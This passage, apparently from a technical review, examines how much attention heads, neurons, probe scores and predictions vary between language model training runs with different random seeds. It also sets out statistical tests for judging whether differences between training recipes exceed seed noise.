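If σ_run = 0.10 and σ_prompt = 0.50, the seed spread is 0.51 for one prompt and 0.11 for the average of a hundred, so the same runs look much more consistent when averaged over many prompts. Both σ values are invented, because no published study has separated the two sources of spread for copying. The formula assumes that every run eventually learns every prompt.

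Averages can similarly hide disagreement between final models. Two runs can both answer 60% of questions correctly without getting the same ones right.

The timing of many individual predictions is fairly reproducible, so training does not divide neatly into stable averages and random details. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models with 124M weights, each with its own initial weights and data order. They followed the models' predictions for a million tokens, each in its own context, over 222 checkpoints. They fitted a smooth curve for each token and dated its learning by the halfway rule that Chang and Bergen had used for whole words.

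These dates had an average correlation of 0.84 between two runs. A typical token's curve in one run was also closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of the other tokens.

Runs can have a correlation of 0.84 and still show a large seed spread, because models learn different tokens at very different times. If each log date is the sum of a part shared by all runs and an independent part for each run, the independent part has a standard deviation 0.4 times the total. For example, if the total standard deviation were 1.5, the seed spread for a typical token would be 0.6, or a factor of about 1.8. Some of that spread would come from curve fitting rather than training.

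Chang and colleagues also found that the later models learned a token, the more their predictions for it differed between runs (correlation 0.43). Models learned frequent tokens earlier and predicted them more consistently across runs. This fits the results on heads and skills reasonably well. Runs with different seeds differ more on what is rare or difficult than on what is common and easy. A long copying prompt that some small models never learn is one of the difficult cases.

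Similar evidence comes from larger models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, compared individual tokens across three runs, apparently of their 1.5B model, and found that the loss for a given token dropped at about the same time in each. They show representative examples without a standard deviation, so the result is encouraging but doesn't measure the spread between seeds for models of that size.

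Their main result explains why a smooth, repeatable loss curve is poor evidence about individual skills. The loss on a typical token stays high, drops within a short period and then levels off. The overall loss falls smoothly because millions of these drops happen at different times. Its shape depends on how many tokens a model learns in each period, not which ones, so two runs could learn many of the same tokens in a different order and have almost identical loss curves.

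Some phases are common to all runs but differ in strength. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a period in which nine 160M PolyPythias runs all performed below chance on a task with a repeated name, apparently because they tended to copy that name. Their lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Any threshold between those values would have divided the runs into two groups, even though all nine went through the same phase. (Three of the nine are the mislabelled weight-seed runs, so there are fewer independent tests than the number suggests.)

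A seed spread is therefore valid only for the kind of measure that produced it. The value of about 0.1 for induction heads in small models is little help in predicting when a run will first copy a long string, and stable average accuracy is little help in predicting either. Comparing two families on one prompt requires repeated runs tested on that prompt. If the comparison averages over a hundred prompts, the baseline should average over the same hundred.

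## How much circuits, probe accuracy and predictions differ between seeds

Two runs can form the same kind of attention head at the same time but in different layers. They can also reach the same accuracy with different answers. Comparing the circuits, probes or predictions of two families therefore requires a separate seed-to-seed baseline for each measure.

Most circuit studies can't provide a seed-to-seed baseline because they examine one model, often at one checkpoint. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they usually don't know whether it exists under another seed.

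### The same heads in different layers

Pythia 14M has six layers of four heads each. Trott found that its previous-token heads tend to end up in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. *Start Making Sense(s)* reports a similar split for the head that attends most strongly from an ambiguous noun to the word that shows which meaning is intended. This head, which may be a previous-token head, is in layer 3 in about half of the nine new runs and in layer 4 in the rest, but it forms over the same period in both cases.

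If the head is in one layer in four of the nine runs and in the other layer in five, its layer differs in 20 of the 36 possible pairs of runs. A researcher with one run from each of two families could easily find the head in different layers even if both families were trained with the same recipe.

These results show where the heads attend, but measuring what they contribute requires disabling them. The experimenters did this in the original 14M run for two layer-3 heads, singly and together, by zeroing the weights that direct their attention. On average, the model lost 21 percentage points more of its performance on ambiguous nouns than when they disabled control heads in the same layer. They didn't repeat the test on the other seeds, so although the layer-4 heads probably have the same function, this hasn't been shown.

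A head's number within its layer is even less informative than its layer. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads, so swapping two heads together with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Head 2 in layer 3 under one seed is therefore no more likely to correspond to head 2 in layer 3 under another seed than to any other head in that layer.

### Matching heads and neurons across runs

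Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared runs without relying on these labels by searching for each head's closest counterpart in other runs. They trained 50 runs for each of many small designs with two, four or eight layers, and five runs for each version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They gave every run the same prompts and recorded each head's table of attention weights. For each head in one run, they calculated the average cosine similarity to each head in the same layer of another run and kept the highest value. They then averaged these highest values over all the other runs. A cosine similarity of 1 means two tables have the same pattern.

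In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average best-match score was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the last layers. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer of the other run, the scores rose only slightly. Most best matches were still at the same depth, but middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often. That fits the split between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia 14M.

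Attention weights are never negative, so even very different heads have some similarity, and a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and a head that attends only to the first token have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a prompt of five tokens and 0.30 on a prompt of fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens, but this arithmetic alone would cause some of the drop. Heads in the early and late layers also resemble their neighbours more, which makes a good match easier to find.

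They also found that heads were considerably more stable in models trained with AdamW, an optimiser that separately shrinks the weights at each step, than in models trained with plain Adam. Because the training recipe affects how stable the heads are, one family's baseline may not suit another. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to have more influence than the stable heads beside them, so a comparison limited to stable heads could leave out some of the most important ones.

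Individual neurons, the single units in the layers between the attention layers, match much less often. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five of the Mistral project's GPT-2 models, each trained from a different seed, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average they got using random mixtures of the other models' neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

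Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold of 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a different one would change these percentages. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four correlations differed by only about 0.1 on average, so a neuron with a counterpart in one run usually had one in all of them. The counterparts also tended to be at similar depths.

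The share of universal neurons also changes during training, rising from under 5% at step 100,000 to nearly 6% at step 300,000 in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025). A comparison between two families would have to use equally trained models and the same threshold. Even two sizes of one family can differ a great deal, with a threefold gap between GPT-2 small and medium.

Two runs can compute the same things even when their neurons overlap little, because a network can spread the same information over different combinations of neurons. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes studies that split activations into more interpretable features and found high similarity even between models of different designs. Bali and colleagues likewise found that the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, is more stable across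 seeds than individual heads. But the review also cites small models that started from different initial weights and learned qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

### Which circuit properties can cross families

Trott proposes comparing circuits separately by function, timing, position, relations to other components and region of weight space. Model families can be compared on whether a given kind of head exists, when it appears, how deep it is and how many such heads there are. They can also be compared on the order of components where the mechanism requires one. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Heads can't be matched by number, because the numbering is arbitrary even between two seeds.

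Comparing depth across models requires relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Pythia 14M has six layers, so a head that moves from layer 3 to layer 4 goes from 50% to 67% of the depth. A gap of that size between single runs from two families of small models could come from the seeds alone. Each layer is a smaller fraction of the depth in a deeper model, but a head's position could also vary by several layers, so a baseline from a six-layer model is only a rough guide.

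Counting heads requires an absolute threshold, such as a minimum attention score. Researchers often look for heads that score, say, three standard deviations above their own model's average, but whether a head passes that test depends partly on how many heads the model has. Pythia 14M has 24 heads, and Pythia 410M has 384. If three heads in the 14M model had the same high score and the rest scored zero, the three would be only 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so none would count. In the 410M model, as many as 38 heads could share that high score and all would count. With an absolute threshold, the share of heads that pass is usually more informative than the number, because families divide their layers into different numbers of heads.

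### Probes in the PolyPythias runs

A probe depends less on where a model stores information, because it can use any direction in the activations. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven tasks. In four, the probe labels words in a sentence with their part of speech, grammatical relation, semantic tag or type of name (such as a person or place). In the other three, it identifies which expressions refer to the same thing, or classifies a sentence's sentiment or a document's topic.

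They used minimum-description-length probes, which measure how concisely a probe can convey the right labels. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a model's activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a probe and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the probe's predictions. The total length of the message is

L = E[ −Σ ln p(label | activations, probe) ] + KL(P ‖ Q).

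The expectation E is the average length of the corrections over P, the distribution of probes that are plausible after training. Q is a fixed distribution that gives higher probability to simple probes with few active weights. KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far P departs from Q, so it penalises complicated probes. Without this penalty, a probe can learn to produce the right labels even from random activations, and we could learn little about the model from the probe's accuracy.

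Van der Wal and colleagues report three measures from these probes.

| Measure | Definition | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | The F1 score, which falls when a probe misses a label or assigns it wrongly, averaged so that rare labels count as much as common ones | Improves from about step 1,000 and mostly levels off by step 10,000 |
| Codelength ratio | Message length with the trained model's activations, divided by the length with the untrained model's | Improves over the same period, with lower values being better |
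| Subspace angle | Angle between the probes from two consecutive checkpoints, from 0° to 90° | Rises to about step 1,000, stays level to step 10,000, then falls to about 20° |

The subspace angle measures change within one run, so it can't show how much two runs differ. Applying the same formula to probes from two seeds would help little, because the two networks may store the same information along unrelated directions. The angle also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, so a family with widely spaced checkpoints could appear to change more only because each angle covers more training.

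Van der Wal and colleagues plot the standard deviation across seeds as shaded bands around the curves, but give no values in the text or appendix. They conclude from the curves that representations remain similar across seeds. To get a number to compare with a gap between two model families, a reader has to retrain the probes on the public checkpoints.

### Why the published correlations are not a baseline

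The paper does report three average correlations between model sizes: 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. For each size, van der Wal and colleagues joined the scores from all tasks and checkpoints into one series. They correlated the series from every pair of sizes, then averaged the correlations over pairs and seeds. Averaging over seeds makes the estimate of agreement between sizes more reliable, but it doesn't measure how much the seeds differ.

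Even the same calculation between seeds would not measure the spread between them because, as with the trajectories of attention heads, correlation does not depend on the level of the scores. Combining tasks and checkpoints also makes a high correlation easy to obtain, because some tasks are much easier than others and nearly all scores rise during training, a pattern that almost any two runs share. Suppose this shared pattern has a standard deviation of 0.25 and each run also has independent variation of 0.025 around it. The correlation would be 0.99, but the two runs would typically differ by about 0.035 on any one task and checkpoint, so a gap of three or four percentage points between two families would be unremarkable.

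### The probe has a seed too

A probe's score also depends on random choices unrelated to pre-training, such as which examples go into the probe's training and test sets. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It tracks one run of OLMo-2 1B through its first 36,000 steps, or about 76B tokens, with a checkpoint every thousand steps.

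One of Reblitz-Richardson's probes had to tell morally better sentences from worse ones when no single word showed which was better. In one pair, someone lies to their parents either to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. The dataset contains 200 such pairs, 160 for training the probe and 40 for testing it. He repeated the experiment with four random splits and dated the onset to the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 0.70.

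The four onsets were at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Every activation came from the same training run, so the pre-training seed did not contribute to this variation. The standard deviation of the onsets' natural logs is 0.32, about three times the estimated seed spread for induction heads in small models. If a researcher had used one split on each of two families and found onsets at steps 4,000 and 7,000, the splits alone could have produced the whole gap.

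This also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson places the onset for these moral sentences at step 5,000, where the average of the four curves reaches 0.70, and the onset for detecting ungrammatical sentences at step 6,000. But in two of the four splits the moral onset comes after step 6,000, and the grammar onset comes from only one split. The order of the two onsets could easily reverse with other splits.

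The small test set probably accounts for much of the variation. Forty pairs contain 80 sentences, so an accuracy of 0.77 in a single layer has a sampling error of nearly five percentage points. Averaging over layers reduces this error, but only slightly if the same sentences are difficult in every layer. The standard deviation across splits was 0.025 at step 5,000 and 0.030 at step 36,000.

Those two values are similar because accuracy was changing slowly by then, but other measures can become more or less variable during training. Reblitz-Richardson also measured fragility, which he defines as how much random noise he could add to the activations before a probe's accuracy fell below 0.60. It averaged 4.31 at step 6,000, with a standard deviation of 1.57 across splits, and 2.49 at step 36,000, with a standard deviation of 0.12. A baseline from the end of training would therefore badly understate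 the noise near the onset. Fragility is also harder to compare between families because a model with larger activations tolerates more noise. Reblitz-Richardson recommends scaling the noise to the size of the activations when comparing layers, and the same precaution makes sense for families.

To separate the two kinds of seed, a researcher can train several probes on each of several pre-training runs. If each run has P independent probes, the variance of the runs' average scores is roughly

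σ²(training) + σ²(probe) / P.

Suppose the probe's standard deviation is 0.030 and the averages of four probes per run have a standard deviation of 0.020. The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 0.013 for the training seed. With only one probe per run, the same runs would have shown a standard deviation of about 0.033, mostly from the probe. Training more probes takes little compute, but it can't replace additional training runs, because even a thousand probes on one run of OLMo would give a very precise score for that run only.

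### Equal accuracy, different answers

Cohen's kappa measures how often two runs choose the same answers, beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here p is the share of questions on which the two runs choose the same option, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each run chooses each option. Kappa is 1 when the runs always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

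Suppose two runs each answer 60 out of 100 four-option questions correctly and choose each option equally often, so that c, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.25. If they choose the same option every time, kappa is 1. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on about 36 questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5. They then agree on about 41 questions, which gives a kappa of 0.22 with the same 60% accuracy.

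Van der Wal and colleagues compared each PolyPythias run with the original run of the same size on several benchmarks. On two sets of science questions, ARC (Easy) and SciQ, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there. If the four options were equally common, the two runs would agree on about 78% of questions at the peak and 63% afterwards. The timing of the decline is approximate, because they tested only two checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 20,000, at steps 3,000 and 13,000. Because every comparison uses the original run, any peculiarity of that run affects all the results.

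The early peak in agreement between seeds may be misleading. Accuracy was only starting to improve at step 1,000, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were initially choosing the same wrong answers. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the question might favour answers with common words, which are the same for every seed. Seeds can therefore agree closely without having learned the same skill.

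They also compared each run's answers during training with its own final answers. Agreement reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose. At step 10,000, a run therefore agrees with its own final answers about as well as two finished runs agree with each other.

These results provide a baseline for comparing families. If Pythia and another model had a kappa of 0.45 on the same questions, they would agree only slightly less than two Pythia runs do. That would be poor evidence that the families behave differently, even though the models would disagree on more than a third of the questions. The paper's appendix also plots kappa for other benchmarks, including tests of physical common sense (PIQA) and pronoun resolution (WinoGrande). Researchers would still need to calculate the baseline for any benchmark the paper leaves out. The results also come only from models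 with at most 410M weights.

### When output distributions converge and diverge

Kappa considers only the option a model prefers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* compares the full set of probabilities that two runs assign to the next token. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions p and q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln [ p(s) / q(s) ],

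where the sum covers every possible next token s. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

Suppose there are two possible words, and one run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. If another run gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.83. Only the second case would count as a disagreement under kappa, because in the first case both runs give "Mary" the higher probability.

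The experimenters averaged this divergence over pairs of PolyPythias runs and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found four phases.

| Phase | Steps | Tokens | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Up to 34M | All runs still give nearly equal probability to every token |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | 34M to 0.5B | Runs learn how common each token is and become much more alike |
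| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | 0.5B to 4.2B | Runs start using context, each in its own way |
| Slow reconvergence | After 2,000 | After 4.2B | Larger models gradually become more alike again |

The runs' average prediction error kept falling throughout, even while they were moving apart. Each run was therefore getting closer to the true distribution of the text while getting further from the other runs. This is possible because runs can improve in different ways. One run might learn to use context in legal text first, and another in computer code.

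The point in training at which two seeds are most alike depends on whether similarity is measured by kappa or KL divergence. Agreement on the science questions was highest near step 1,000, when the output distributions had already begun to separate sharply. The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The probabilities can also move apart for some time before they change which answer a model prefers.

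Model size mainly affects the last phase. Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they were at the start of training. The experiment may underestimate the advantage of size, because one of its five 410M runs, seed 3, had a loss spike during training and appears in four of the ten pairs. The largest models tested are small by current standards, so extending the trend to 7B models would be speculative.

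Runs agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on infrequent tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. The spread between seeds could therefore be small when averaged over ordinary text but large on names or technical terms.

The researchers repeated the analysis on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found broadly the same phases. The MultiBERTs runs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but the suite has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so the earlier phases aren't visible.

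KL divergence requires both models to choose from the same set of tokens, so it can't directly compare Pythia with OLMo, which have different tokenizers. The experimenters suggest converting the probabilities to words or bytes, but leave this to future work. Kappa avoids the problem by comparing multiple-choice answers, so it is the more practical measure at present.

### Measures from least to most variable

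These measures have no common unit, so their order below is a judgement about how well one run predicts another run of the same recipe. The placement of the probe scores is especially uncertain because their standard deviations are not published.

| Measure | Variation between seeds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of previous-token heads | No reported failures in 36 runs | Trott |
| Timing of early heads | Seed spread of about 0.1 in small models | Aoyama and colleagues; Howe |
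| Probe scores over training | Similar curves, with standard deviations shown only as shading | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Relative depth of a head | One layer out of six in Pythia 14M | Trott; *Start Making Sense(s)* |
| Attention patterns of matched heads | Average best match from 1.0 down to about 0.70 in an eight-layer model | Bali and colleagues |
| Answers to individual questions | Kappa of about 0.5 after the early peak | van der Wal and colleagues |
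| Probabilities of infrequent tokens | Further apart at the end of training than at the start | *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* |
| Individual neurons | About 1% to 4% have a close counterpart in other runs | Gurnee and colleagues |
| A head's number within its layer | No correspondence, because the numbering is arbitrary | Follows from the architecture |

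## Calculating how large a difference must be

The same arithmetic turns each measure's seed spread into a threshold difference, the size of difference between two recipes that seed spread alone would exceed only 5% of the time, counting both directions. The examples use emergence times on the natural-log scale, but the method also works for accuracies and other scores whose values across seeds roughly follow a bell curve.

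### The formula and its assumptions

Suppose an event typically occurs at the same time in recipes A and B, and the logarithm of its date has standard deviation σ across runs of each recipe. If the runs are independent, the average log date has variance σ²/n_A over n_A runs of A and σ²/n_B over n_B runs of B. The difference between the two averages then has variance σ²/n_A + σ²/n_B.

Nobody knows σ, so researchers substitute the seed spread s that they measured. To allow for the error in s, they use Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. The threshold difference is

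D = t × s × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where t is the value that Student's distribution exceeds, in either direction, 5% of the time. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of runs behind s minus the number of averages calculated from them. Ten runs of one recipe give 9 degrees of freedom and a t of 2.26. With unlimited runs, t falls to 1.96.

If the logarithms of two dates differ by D, the dates differ by a factor of e^D. The last three columns give that factor for three values of s.

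| Comparison | Formula | Threshold | s = 0.1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two single runs, s from ten other runs | 2.26 × s × √2 | 3.2s | 1.38 | 2.61 | 4.95 |
| One run against ten | 2.26 × s × √(1 + 1/10) | 2.4s | 1.27 | 2.04 | 3.27 |
| Three against three | 2.78 × s × √(2/3) | 2.3s | 1.25 | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| Six against six | 2.23 × s × √(2/6) | 1.3s | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.90 |
| Ten against ten | 2.10 × s × √(2/10) | 0.94s | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

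Two single runs therefore need dates that differ by a factor of about 1.4, 2.6 or 5.0, depending on the seed spread. In the three comparisons between equal groups, s combines the spreads of both recipes:

s = √[ ((n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²) / (n_A + n_B − 2) ].

The first row applies when s comes from a third recipe, such as a smaller model in one of the families. If the ten runs follow A's own recipe, it is better to compare B's run with their average, which lowers the threshold from 3.2s to 2.4s. A's published run then counts as one of the ten.

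All five thresholds assume that the logarithms follow a bell curve with the same spread for both recipes, and that the runs are independent. They also assume that the researcher chose the event and the criterion before seeing which gap was largest.

A gap above the threshold is evidence that the event tends to happen at different times under the two recipes. It doesn't show that the corpus or the architecture causes the difference. The same threshold can be used to test for an effect of the corpus only if the runs differ in nothing but corpus and seed.

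### One new run against a small group

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, review the methods for doing this. The basic test for one case y* against n controls with average m is

t = (y* − m) / [ s √((n + 1)/n) ],

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the "one run against ten" formula rearranged.

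Dividing the difference by s, the standard deviation of the control runs, and treating the result as a z-score is a mistake because it assumes that s is exactly right. In small samples s is often too small, which makes the z-score too large. With ten controls, a rule of "more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average" would flag about 9% of ordinary new runs instead of 5%. With three controls, it would flag about 23%.

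### The rule in training steps

When the seed spread is small compared with the step at which a transition occurs, the rule also works in steps. Van der Wal and colleagues' published training-phase transitions include two such cases. At 160M, the second transition comes at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 800 steps, so two single runs would have to differ by about 2,600 steps. At 70M, it comes at step 28,000 on average, with a spread of 3,100 steps, so they would have to differ by about 9,900.

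Using logarithms gives much the same answer for the first case. A spread of 800 around 18,000 is about 0.044 on the log scale, which gives a threshold ratio of 1.15, or 2,800 steps above 18,000. In the second case, the ratio is about 1.4, so the limits are roughly steps 20,000 and 40,000, compared with 18,100 and 37,900 for the calculation in steps.

The rule fails for the first transition at 410M, which occurs at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. The threshold is about 72,000 steps, or 76,000 with the correct t for the eight runs used to estimate the spread. A run can reach the transition at most 18,000 steps earlier than this average, so no recipe could count as earlier under this rule.

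Taking logarithms keeps both limits above zero, but the range can still be very wide. In a hypothetical example that would match the published summary, seven runs are at step 10,000 and one is at step 74,000, giving a log-scale spread of 0.71. A new run would differ significantly from those eight if it came before about step 2,200 or after about step 76,000. The range is this wide because the one late run determines most of the spread. If the real data look like this, ranks are safer.

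### How uncertain the seed spread is

The estimate s is imprecise. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from s√((n − 1)/χ²_high) to s√((n − 1)/χ²_low), where χ²_high and χ²_low cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs behind s | True spread, as a multiple of s | Threshold for two single runs |
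|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 6.1s |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.9s |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 3.2s |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 2.9s |

If three runs give a spread of 0.1, the true spread could therefore easily be 0.05 or 0.5. The thresholds in the last column allow for this imprecision, which is why the multiplier nearly doubles when the number of runs drops from ten to three. They keep the false-positive rate at 5% over many studies, but they can't correct an unlucky estimate in one study. If ten seeds give s = 0.1, the true ratio that would be exceeded by chance 5% of the time could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7.

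Statistical tests can find a difference between two sets of training runs even when the same algorithm produced both. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They compared two sets of runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with five seeds in each set. A standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031), and a bootstrap confidence interval also excluded zero.

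A table of thresholds doesn't account for the possibility that B's recipe has a larger spread than A's. If s comes from ten runs like A's but B's true spread is twice as large, single runs of A and B would differ by more than 3.2s about 19% of the time, instead of 5%, even when both recipes have the same typical date. One run of B isn't enough to detect this, because spread can't be estimated from a single date.

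When both recipes have several runs, Welch's t-test removes the assumption of equal spreads. It compares

t = (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

with Student's distribution, where m_A and m_B are the two averages and the degrees of freedom are approximately

ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ s_A⁴/(n_A²(n_A − 1)) + s_B⁴/(n_B²(n_B − 1)) ].

With three runs each and equal spreads, ν is 4 and the threshold is 2.3s, as before. As one spread becomes much larger than the other, ν falls towards 2 and the threshold rises towards 3.5s, where s² is the average of the two variances. The formula cannot be used if either recipe has only one run, because it divides by n − 1, which is then zero.

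*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) simulated thousands of comparisons to see which tests remain reliable with few seeds. It recommends Welch's test, but the test's false-positive rate sometimes exceeded 5% when the data were skewed or fell into two groups. In doubtful cases, the paper suggests a stricter significance level such as 1%, which raises the threshold for two single runs from 3.2s to 4.6s.

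Their results also support taking logarithms of emergence times. When they drew both samples from log-normal distributions with unequal spreads, tests of the average still gave about 7% false positives, even with more than 50 runs per sample. If emergence times really are log-normal, their logarithms are normally distributed and therefore not skewed.

### Runs that share a seed

In some suites, the runs of two recipes come in pairs that share a seed. The researcher can then subtract one log date from the other within each pair and calculate the standard deviation s_D of the differences. The average difference has to exceed t × s_D/√n, where t has n − 1 degrees of freedom.

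| Pairs | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 s_D |
| 6 | 1.05 s_D |
| 10 | 0.72 s_D |

Pairing helps only if runs with the same seed tend to be early or late together. If their log dates have a correlation of r, s_D is about s√(2(1 − r)). Pairing halves the degrees of freedom, so with three pairs the paired threshold is lower than the unpaired 2.3s only if r is above about 0.6. With Parc's six seeds, pairing helps at much lower correlations.

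### Using ranks instead of a spread

Comparing runs by rank requires neither a bell curve nor an estimate of s. Suppose a researcher has dates for ten runs of recipe A and one run of recipe B. If the recipes are the same, the eleven runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. B's run then has a 1 in 11 chance of being the earliest and the same chance of being the latest, so it falls outside the range of the other ten 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

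Falling outside the range of all ten seeds is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. To bring the probability down to 5%, recipe A would need 39 runs, or 19 if the researcher had predicted the direction in advance. Even the 25 MultiBERTs give a probability of 7.7%.

A second run of B is far more useful than dozens of extra runs of A. If the runs are exchangeable, the chance that B's two runs both rank above or both rank below all ten of A's is 2 in 66, or 3%. With three runs of each recipe, the chance of complete separation is 10%, so no two-sided rank test can reach the 5% level. With four runs of each, the chance is 2 in 70, or 2.9%.

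The simulations of Colas and colleagues are consistent with this arithmetic. With three runs per group, the standard rank test never detected a difference, however large it was. They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group. A permutation test reassigns the runs to the two groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Their version gave too many false positives in small samples, but an exact test can't if the runs are exchangeable, so their code probably handled ties with the observed grouping incorrectly.

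Ranks don't solve the problem of unequal spreads. If B's recipe has the same typical date as A's but twice the spread, a single run of B falls outside the range of ten A runs about 46% of the time. It would then be correct to conclude that the recipes differ, but wrong to conclude that B is later. Dates from a coarse grid also produce ties. If B's run and A's latest run fall in the same gap between checkpoints, we can't tell whether B's run is outside A's range.

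### The break-even spread

Often nobody has measured the seed spread for either model in a published comparison. It is still possible to work out how small the spread would have to be for the gap to count. The break-even spread is the largest seed spread at which an observed difference would still exceed the threshold difference. For two single runs, it is

s* = ln(ratio) / 3.2.

For other comparisons, the multiplier from the first table replaces 3.2.

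| Ratio between two single runs | Break-even spread |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.72 |

A reader can compare this number with spreads from similar events. For example, a ratio of 2 has a break-even spread of 0.22, about twice the estimate of 0.1 for induction heads in small models. If the larger models vary as little across seeds, the difference would be larger than seed variance explains. But 0.22 is below the upper bound of 0.32 for attention to the word before an ambiguous noun in Pythia 14M, so that bound alone would not show whether seed variance could explain the difference.

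The multiplier of 3.2 applies when the comparison spread comes from ten runs. With three runs, the multiplier is 6.1, and a ratio of 2 has a break-even spread of 0.11.

Because models are tested only at saved checkpoints, most dates are intervals, and the ratio should use their least favourable ends. If A seems to be earlier, divide the last checkpoint at which B fails by the first checkpoint at which A passes:

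smallest ratio = (last failure of B) / (first pass of A).

Suppose A fails at 1B tokens and passes at 2B, while B fails at 5B and passes at 6B. The midpoints on the log scale are 1.4B and 5.5B, a ratio of 3.9 with a break-even spread of 0.42. The least favourable ratio is 5/2, or 2.5, with a break-even spread of 0.29. If the seed spread is 0.3, the difference is large enough using the midpoints but slightly too small using the least favourable ratio. The result therefore depends on where the events fell between checkpoints.

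The same rule covers events outside the grid. If A already passes at its first checkpoint, that checkpoint is its first pass, and the true gap can only be larger. If B never passes, its last checkpoint is its last failure. But if B, the apparently later model, already passes at its first checkpoint, its last failure is unknown and could be at zero, so the ratio has no lower limit. A ratio of 1 or less means the intervals touch or overlap, so the order is unclear however small the seed spread is.

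The grid can also distort s. If all ten baseline runs fall in one gap, the estimated spread is zero, and any difference at all would appear significant. It is safer to use the largest s that the ten dates could have, which puts five of them at each end of the gap. In Pythia's gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000, that value is about 0.37, so two single runs would need dates that differ by a factor of about 3.2. (The earlier limit of about 0.3 applies to the true spread, not to s.)

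### Runs that never show the event

An average date can't be calculated if some runs never show the event. The log-rank test, which medical researchers use to compare survival times, can include these runs because it uses only the order of events and the number of runs that have not yet had one. *Delayed treatment effects, treatment switching and heterogeneous patient populations*, a paper on cancer trials, gives the calculation.

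At each date when some run reaches the event, let n_A and n_B be the numbers of runs in each recipe that have not yet reached it, n their total, and d the number of runs that reach it at that date. If the recipes are the same, the expected number of these events in A and its variance are

e = d × n_A / n

v = d × n_A × n_B × (n − d) / [ n² (n − 1) ].

The test adds up the differences between actual and expected events in A over all dates, then divides by the square root of the summed variances:

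z = Σ(d_A − e) / √Σv.

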